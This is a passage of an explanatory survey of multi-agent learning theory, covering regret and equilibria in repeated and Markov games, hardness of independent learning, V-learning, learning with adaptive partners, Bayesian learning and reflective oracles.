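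The guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose both robots start with a 50% chance of going to the crate. The crate is then worth 2 points on average and boxes are worth 3, so both robots shift towards boxes, which makes the crate worth even less. If Hedge multiplies each weight by e^0.1 for every point an action would have earned on average, each robot chooses the crate only about 1% of the time after 20 rounds. They end up with 3 points each and no regret, because going to the crate alone would have earned nothing. They would end up at the crate only if they started with a probability above 75% of going there. Garrido-Merchán lists this among the known failures of noisy independent learning, which tends to select the equilibrium that is safer with an unpredictable partner rather than the one that earns more points.

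### Games in which the situation changes

In a *Markov game*, the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the next state. Every agent sees the state and has its own rewards, and the agents play many episodes of H steps each. A common shortcut is for each agent to treat the others as part of its environment and use an ordinary single-agent learning method. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct if the others' behaviour is fixed but fails if they are also learning.

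Regret now compares an agent with the best fixed policy instead of the best fixed action. Even with only ten states, ten steps and five actions, there are 5^100 policies that choose an action based only on the current state and step, which is too many for Hedge to keep a weight for each.

Policies with memory are even more numerous, and they can earn more. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives an example with two steps. The opponent picks 1 or 2 at random and then repeats its choice. The learner earns half a point if the opponent's first choice is 1, and another half point if it matches the opponent's second choice. Without memory, the learner averages 0.5 points however it plays. If it uses its first reward to work out what the opponent chose, it averages 0.75.

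Foster and colleagues prove that in general-sum Markov games, where the players' interests may partly conflict, no polynomial-time algorithm run independently by every player can guarantee them all low regret. The proof for two players with memoryless policies assumes that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof for three players whose policies may use memory assumes that these problems have no randomised polynomial-time algorithm either. The result holds even if the algorithm is given a full description of the game. It also holds if a central computer chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise separately when they carry them out.

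### Using low regret to find a Nash equilibrium

The proof is a reduction from finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Each episode of the Markov game repeats the one-shot game H times, and the state records what the players did. The reduction uses a hypothetical algorithm that produces 1,000 pairs of memoryless policies, one pair per episode, that give both players low regret.

A player that knows all 1,000 pairs but not which one is in use can forecast its opponent's next move by giving more weight to the policies that predicted earlier moves well. In an episode of 1,000 steps, its forecasts of the opponent's probabilities are off by at most about six percentage points on average, so the player can choose nearly the best reply for most of the episode.

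This way of playing is itself a single policy with memory, so a player with low regret can't gain much from it. Both players must therefore be choosing nearly the best replies to each other at some step and state in at least one pair of policies. Since they randomise separately, those choices form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A computer can find it by checking every pair, step and state. If the learning algorithm ran in polynomial time, the whole procedure would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time.

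The argument fails if the policies in the list can use memory, because the opponent might notice the deviation and punish it for the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a third player, the *kibitzer*, using a construction by Christian Borgs and co-authors. At each step, the kibitzer advises one of the other two players to switch to a particular action. It receives whatever that player would have gained by switching, and the player loses the same amount. The others can't punish the kibitzer, because whatever they do, it can give some advice that earns it at least zero. If the kibitzer has low regret, switching would usually gain the other two players little, so they are close to a Nash equilibrium. It is an open question whether the problem is also hard for two players with memory.

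### How V-learning avoids the obstacle

V-learning, which Chi Jin and co-authors published in 2021, finds coarse correlated equilibria of Markov games in polynomial time. The agents first learn independently over many episodes. Afterwards, they use shared random bits to choose which past policies to replay at each step. V-learning doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because it doesn't guarantee low regret while the agents are learning.

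Its final policy also prevents a player from using the trick of identifying the opponent's policy. Foster and colleagues show that this final policy is a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) joint policies, where K is the number of learning episodes, H is the number of steps in each episode, and S is the number of states. With 10,000 episodes, ten steps and ten states, this maximum has about four million digits. A player can narrow down 1,000 possibilities by watching a few moves, but a ten-step episode is too short to narrow down this many.

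Shared random bits also make low regret possible. For example, the agents could run V-learning for the first 10,000 of a million episodes and then use the shared bits to replay its result in the rest. The hardness theorem therefore depends on the agents having no shared randomness. Agents with the same operator can easily share a random seed, so the theorem is a weaker obstacle for them. Agents that belong to rivals would also have to agree on a learning procedure and on when to stop using it.

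### When later rewards count for less

In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study games in which each step counts for less than the one before by a fixed factor. They prove that, for every such factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find policies that keep the regret of independently randomising players below some inverse power of the game's size.

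This proof needs a stronger assumption. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps later counts for only about 1/38,000 as much. The reduction can therefore use only about log n steps for a one-shot game with n actions, which is enough for only a rough forecast of the opponent. A rough forecast yields only a rough Nash equilibrium, which a known method can find in about n^(log n) time. To rule out anything faster, Yorulmaz and colleagues assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which is that finding the other end of a path in a PPAD network takes exponential time.

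A method that refuted ETH would also refute the PPAD version, because one can translate the path problem into 3-SAT with only a proportional increase in size. If the refutations of ETH that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are correct, this theorem's assumption is false and its conclusion is unsupported. The main results of Foster and colleagues don't depend on ETH.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm that agents can run without communicating or sharing random bits. Agents change their behaviour slowly in the early steps of an episode and quickly in the later ones, because an early change alters which situations come up afterwards. In an undiscounted game, the average regret after T episodes is on the order of T^(−3/(3H+1)), which shrinks very slowly if H is large. In a discounted game, the agents can ignore distant steps, so the number of episodes they need is quasi-polynomial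 in 1/ε.

A quasi-polynomial number of episodes can still be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an infinite horizon, a player's total cost is at most 10. To guarantee average regret of at most 0.1, the agents would have to learn over the first 51 steps. The formula then gives an upper bound of more than 10^66 episodes, though fewer may be enough. In simulations of four small games, regret fell within 1,000 episodes when the agents learned the exact value of every action after each episode. Agents that learned only from their own experience needed far more episodes, and in that case the theorem also requires that they reach every state often enough.

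### The cost of joint actions

Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions between them, but 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions. A learner that had to try every joint action would need almost ten million trials per state. An eleventh agent would multiply this by five.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a central learner that controls both players in a two-player game. The learner either finds an approximate Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to that of the best exact one, or may report that no exact equilibrium with memoryless strategies exists. Its sample bound is proportional to the number of joint actions. With five actions per player, there are only 25 joint actions for two players, but ten players would have about 9.8 million, which would make the bound prohibitive.

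V-learning avoids this problem because each agent keeps track only of its own actions. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in H, S and the largest number of actions any one agent has, divided by ε². In the example, that largest number is five, however many agents there are. Agents can learn both coarse correlated equilibria and *correlated equilibria* this way. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent wouldn't gain by deviating even after seeing which action the shared draw assigns to it.

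No method can do the same for Nash equilibria in general, because finding even an approximate one can take exponentially many queries in the number of players, even in one-shot games. Foster and colleagues use this to prove a second lower bound for independent learning, this time without unproved assumptions. In some games with m players, any algorithm that starts without knowing the game needs at least 2^(Ω(m)) queries to find a list of policies with low regret, unless the list is exponentially long. This holds even if each query reveals the exact rewards and transition probabilities for one joint action in one state. The difficulty comes from the number of players, since the number of states, steps and individual actions in these games is only polynomial in m. With a small, fixed number of players, an algorithm can feasibly learn the whole game.

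### Teams with a shared goal

These hardness results are about players whose interests may conflict. If the agents share all rewards and see the full state, the best joint policy is an equilibrium in which no agent has regret. An algorithm given the game's description can find this policy by ordinary planning.

Learning to coordinate can still go wrong. If "both left" and "both right" are equally good, two agents that have each learned this may choose different sides. A team can also get stuck at a local optimum, like the rescuers who always enter the left door. If the two robots were both scored on their combined points, they could stay with the boxes for 6 points, although lifting the crate together would earn 8.

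A team can reach such a local optimum without trying every joint action. Ziang Song, Song Mei and Yu Bai showed in 2022 that agents with a shared reward can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium from a number of samples that grows with the sum of their action counts, which is 50 in the example. One agent improves its policy while the others keep theirs fixed, then another does the same. Each change raises the shared reward, so the process has to end.

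*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) uses a similar approach for very large teams. A coordinator directs n identical agents but can observe only k of them at each step. Suppose it manages 1,000 robots, each of which is idle, busy or charging. There are about 10^477 ways to assign these states to the robots. If only the number of robots in each state matters, there are 501,501 possibilities. If the coordinator counts the states of just 20 randomly chosen robots, there are 231.

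The coordinator first learns a good policy from such samples while the robots' shared policy stays fixed. The robots then improve their policy while the coordinator's stays fixed, and the two keep alternating. This produces an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 1/√k, ignoring constants and logarithms. As in an opinion poll, the error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. The proportion of busy robots in a random sample of 100 is typically within about five percentage points of the true figure, whether there are a thousand robots or a million.

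Anand and Karmarkar highlight the case where k grows like log n, which keeps the number of samples polylogarithmic in n. When n is a million, log n is only about 14, and 1/√14 is about 0.27, so a more accurate result needs a larger sample. The theorem also requires the robots to be interchangeable and to affect one another only through the coordinator, so it doesn't cover robots that block each other's aisles. The equilibrium may be a poor one, such as carrying boxes when the crate is available.

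### Several language models or one

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask whether it takes fewer examples to train several specialised language models than to train one model to do the whole task. In their setup, either one model writes the entire answer, or several models write successive parts, each seeing the prompt and everything written so far. The reward for the whole answer is the average of the rewards for its parts.

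The advantage of specialised models over a single model depends on whether the parts are independent. If the reward for each part depends only on the prompt and that part, the hardest part determines the number of examples needed. If the reward also depends on what earlier models wrote, the numbers of examples needed for each part add up. For example, if three parts would take about 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples to learn separately, specialised models would need on the order of 5,000 examples when the parts are independent. They would need on the order of 8,000 when the parts are dependent, and may then have little or no advantage over a single model.

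A developer can also train the models as though the parts were independent when they aren't. Su and Wu measure this mismatch by how much the simplified reward differs from the real one, and show that specialised models keep their advantage only when the mismatch meets certain conditions. Many practical systems have dependent parts. In a common design, one model plans, another solves the problem and a third checks the solution, so even a good solution may be worthless if the plan is bad.

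The analysis also assumes that training finds the policies that score best on the data. It therefore leaves out the difficulty independent learners face in games, where each has to adapt while the others are changing.

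## Learning to cooperate with a partner who is also adapting

Ordinary regret in a repeated game takes the other players' moves as given, so it ignores how they would have reacted if the agent had behaved differently. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses a measure that includes these reactions. In its model, Alice and Bob play the same game forever, and Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her *adaptive regret* is the difference between her long-run average payoff and what she would have averaged if she had played the best fixed strategy from the first round, with Bob reacting to it throughout.

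### One wrong first move

One of their examples can be set in a warehouse. In each round, Alice goes to the left or the right loading bay, while Bob goes left, goes right or works alone. She scores 2 if they meet, 0 if they go to different bays and 1 if Bob works alone. One possible Bob goes left until Alice goes right, then works alone for ever. Another possible Bob does the same with the bays reversed. Game theorists call such strategies *grim triggers*.

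Alice could average 2 with either Bob by always going to the correct bay, but she has to make her first choice before seeing him act. If she goes left, she can average 2 with the first Bob but only 1 with the second. Her averages with the two Bobs can't add up to more than 3, so the most she can guarantee is 1.5, which she achieves by tossing a coin to choose a bay and then staying with it. Unlike the learner in the work on irreversible mistakes, Alice has no mentor to ask about such choices.

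### Partners who forgive mistakes

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider *flexible* partners. Bob is flexible if Alice can evaluate any of her fixed strategies within a bounded time, whatever has happened before. Formally, each strategy e has a long-run value μ_e. If Alice follows e for the next s rounds, the expected difference between her average payoff in those rounds and μ_e must be at most c/s^r. The constants c and r must be the same after every history, with r greater than 1/4. With c = 1 and r = 1/2, for example, Alice can estimate a strategy's long-run value from 10,000 rounds with an expected error of at most 0.01. The *strategic experts* algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo introduced in 2003, has no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

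Many natural learning rules aren't flexible. In *fictitious play*, Bob assumes that Alice will choose each action as often as she has in the past, and he picks the best reply. If she has gone left 1,000 times and then tries the right bay for 500 rounds, Bob keeps going left and she scores 0 every time. He will follow her only when she has gone right more often than left, after which she would score 2 every round. If she had gone left a million times first, even a trial of 500,000 rounds would give the wrong answer, so no single c and r work for every history.

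Bob is *open-ended* if, whatever has happened before, Alice eventually averages μ_e by committing to e forever. Fictitious play meets this condition for fixed actions in games where the players share all payoffs, because the rounds Alice spends waiting for Bob to adapt don't affect an infinite average. Grim triggers don't meet it, because one wrong move by Alice permanently lowers what she can earn.

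Another algorithm, from Poland and Hutter, allows the time needed for a trial to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After a million rounds, that root is about 32, but a partner using fictitious play might take another million rounds to adjust.

### Why neither settling nor exploring works

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm can succeed with every open-ended partner. For every N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, whatever algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended Bob makes her adaptive regret at least

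½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be any positive number smaller than (N − 2)/N. For very small δ, the bound is about 0.06 for N = 3 and 0.32 for N = 10, and it approaches one half as N grows.

The proof uses a game with N bays, in which Alice scores 1 if she and Bob choose the same bay and 0 otherwise. Suppose N = 10 and her algorithm always settles on one bay eventually. If Bob chose at random, she would have settled with 99% probability by some round, say the 5,000th. There must also be a bay she has at most a 10% chance of settling on, say bay 7.

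We can now construct a Bob who chooses at random for 5,000 rounds. After that, he goes to bay 7 whenever Alice went there in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. If she had always gone to bay 7, her average would have been 1. But she has probably settled at another bay, where she meets him a tenth of the time and cannot tell him from a Bob who is always random. Her expected average is at most about 0.2.

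Suppose instead that Alice never stops exploring. If Bob knows her algorithm, he can calculate how long she is likely to stay at each bay before trying another. He chooses at random until she has almost certainly moved on, and joins her only if she stays longer. He can keep the total chance of a wrong prediction below 1% by allowing a 0.5% chance the first time, 0.25% the second time, and so on. Every bay has a long-run value of 1, because Bob would join Alice there for good if she ever committed to it. But she almost never stays long enough to find this out, and averages about 0.1.

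Alice could also leave it to chance whether she ever settles on one bay. The first Bob does more harm if she is likely to settle, and the second if she is likely to keep exploring. With ten bays, at least one of the two Bobs leaves her 0.36 or more below the best fixed bay, whatever the probability that she settles. The theorem uses a simpler formula, which gives 0.32.

The theorem holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Her difficulty is a lack of information. She can learn what a bay is worth from Bob's behaviour only if she stays there long enough, and more computing power wouldn't help her work out how long that is. This result differs from the hardness results for independent learners, some of which hold even when the players have a full description of the game.

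However, Bob may need to compute something that no machine can. To predict when Alice will move, he can simulate her algorithm until it has almost certainly changed bays. If her algorithm might settle in one bay instead, the simulation may never finish. It is therefore an open question whether some computable algorithm has no adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner.

The theorem also constructs a different Bob for each algorithm, and no single Bob defeats them all. An Alice who always went to bay 7 would do very well with the Bob in the first example. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every partner, but Alice may still do well with the partners she is likely to meet.

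### Bayesian learners and the grain of truth

If Alice is a Bayesian with some idea of which strategies Bob is likely to use, she can start with a prior over them and always choose the best reply to her current beliefs. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies repeated games in which both players do this and later payoffs count for less. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a *grain of truth*, the players will eventually predict each other accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

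Even a small grain of truth is useful. Suppose Bob's strategy involves no randomness and Alice initially gave it a probability of 1%. Whenever he does something she thought less than 50% likely, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability of his true strategy. That probability can't exceed 100%, so he can surprise her in this way at most six times.

But accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation. Suppose Alice gives each of the two grim-trigger Bobs a probability of one half. Her prior contains a grain of truth whichever Bob she meets, but she has to choose a bay before finding out which Bob he is. If she chooses the wrong bay, Bob will work alone for ever. She will predict this perfectly but earn only 1 point per round.

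The grain-of-truth condition is also hard to satisfy when both players are learning, because Alice's strategy depends on her beliefs about Bob, whose strategy depends on his beliefs about her. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many games, if the players' beliefs meet a condition called neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain wouldn't be played.

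In a 1996 version of the paper, Nachbar gives an example that we can again set at two loading bays. Alice and Bob each gain a point if they meet and lose one if they don't. Each believes that the other either always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. Suppose Alice goes left in the first round and Bob goes right. She now knows that he doesn't always go left, so her best choice next is to go right. For the same reason, he goes left, and they miss each other again.

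Each has now seen the other at both bays and concludes that the other is tossing a coin. This would make the other equally likely to be at either bay, so neither has a reason to switch bays. They may miss each other forever, even though each plays a best reply to its beliefs. Both are in fact following the strategy "see where the other goes first, then always go there", which neither had considered that the other might use.

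Adding this strategy to the list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the longer list may be more complicated still. Roughly, a list is neutral if it treats players and actions alike, includes simple variants of every strategy on it, and includes some strategies without randomness. Suppose Alice wants to meet Bob and he wants to avoid her. For every non-random strategy of hers, Bob could use a simple variant to avoid her in every round. If her strategy is on her list, such a variant is on Bob's list, because the lists are neutral. But if she can learn to predict that variant, she would do better to change her behaviour and meet him, so her original strategy wasn't the best reply to her beliefs.

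Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves a more general version of this result. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. He finds that under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Nachbar's theorem may therefore be less of an obstacle for partners trying to coordinate than for opponents.

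### Reflective oracles

If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced an oracle for such cases. It answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle.

A program could query a reflective oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite, as in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The definition of a reflective oracle allows any answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query, which is one half here.

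*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains its own best replies. Earlier classes of this kind were very small. One was for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in that class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another one of them. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property because the best reply can then be to cooperate again after a defection.

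The class that Leike and colleagues construct contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, including all computable strategies. A Bayesian agent can give each of these programs some probability. To choose between two actions worth, for example, 0.7 and 0.4, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half. It is, so the agent takes the first action. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then randomises too. A program with access to the oracle can make the choice in both cases, so the Bayesian agent's own strategy is in the class.

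*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem. The theorem's neutrality condition requires each random strategy to have a non-random counterpart that takes only actions the random one might take. The new class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of the t-th program on the list whenever that program is non-random, so each non-random strategy takes an action in some round that this one never would.

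No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that an algorithm can keep revising its guesses so that they approach the right answers, but nobody can tell when they are close enough. The halting problem is also limit-computable, since an algorithm can guess that a program never stops and change its answer if the program stops. To approximate the oracle, the algorithm chooses approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the programs for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. For ten questions, there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers.

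If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth. In one example, a player wins a third of the time by always choosing heads. It could win more by sometimes choosing tails, but it never tries because its prior assigns a high probability to any change leaving it with nothing forever. *Thompson sampling* avoids this by forcing the player to explore. The player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game.

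That guarantee covers only what an agent can still earn. After a wrong first move with a grim-trigger Bob, 1 point per round is the best Alice can do. The guarantee also discounts later rewards, so it doesn't contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem. If Bob would join Alice only after a very long wait, waiting would raise her long-run average but may be worth almost nothing in discounted terms.

The 2016 paper stated that the Kalai–Lehrer result applied to its class, but Wyeth and colleagues say it didn't fully prove this, and they supply the proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle come close to playing an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles and a variant called the reflective universal inductor to give agents a grain of truth about their own future behaviour.

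The assumption that everybody uses the same oracle is strong. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask where the other will go, then go there. Both going left and both going right are consistent outcomes, and the oracle picks one. If they used different oracles, one could send Alice left while the other sent Bob right. Sharing an oracle therefore solves part of their coordination problem. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

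### What cooperation demands of the partner

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. In one version, his strategy must be the simplest program among the best replies to his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure that she will always go left, he will not use a grim trigger, because the simpler program "always go left" earns as much. If he thinks that she is equally likely to keep to either bay, a more complicated program that adapts to her may be worthwhile.

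In another version, a level-0 player follows a fixed strategy, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on, with a limit on Bob's level. This would also exclude many strange partners. If Bob shared Alice's payoffs, choosing at random until she moves on would hurt him, and he could instead use his knowledge of her algorithm to meet her more often. But both versions require Bob to have reasonable beliefs about Alice, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding learning algorithms with guarantees under either version to future work.

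Alice can achieve low regret if Bob's memory is bounded. Suppose his choices depend only on her last 20 actions. She can go to a bay 20 times to clear his memory of anything else, then measure her average payoff there over the next 100 rounds. Testing ten bays this way takes 1,200 rounds, after which she can settle at the one that did best. This requires Bob to forget what happened earlier, which rules out ordinary fictitious play. His memory must also be small enough for the method to be practical. With a 50-bit counter, he could wait until Alice had visited the same bay about 10^15 times in a row before joining her, which would take 36 million years at one round per second.

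Alice and Bob could instead follow a convention, such as always using the lowest-numbered bay. Alice then has nothing to learn, but Bob must know and follow the same convention.

Communication can replace a prior agreement about which bay to use. In the grim-trigger example, one bit from Bob before the first round would tell Alice which bay to choose and raise her guaranteed average from 1.5 to 2. With ten bays, four bits are enough to tell her which one to choose and stay in. Nachbar acknowledges that players who kept missing each other might well start talking, but he excludes this because he wants to explain equilibrium by repeated play alone. For a message to help, Alice has to understand Bob's language and have a reason to believe him. If they both gain by meeting, he has no reason to mislead her, but if he gains by avoiding her, she can't rely on what he says.
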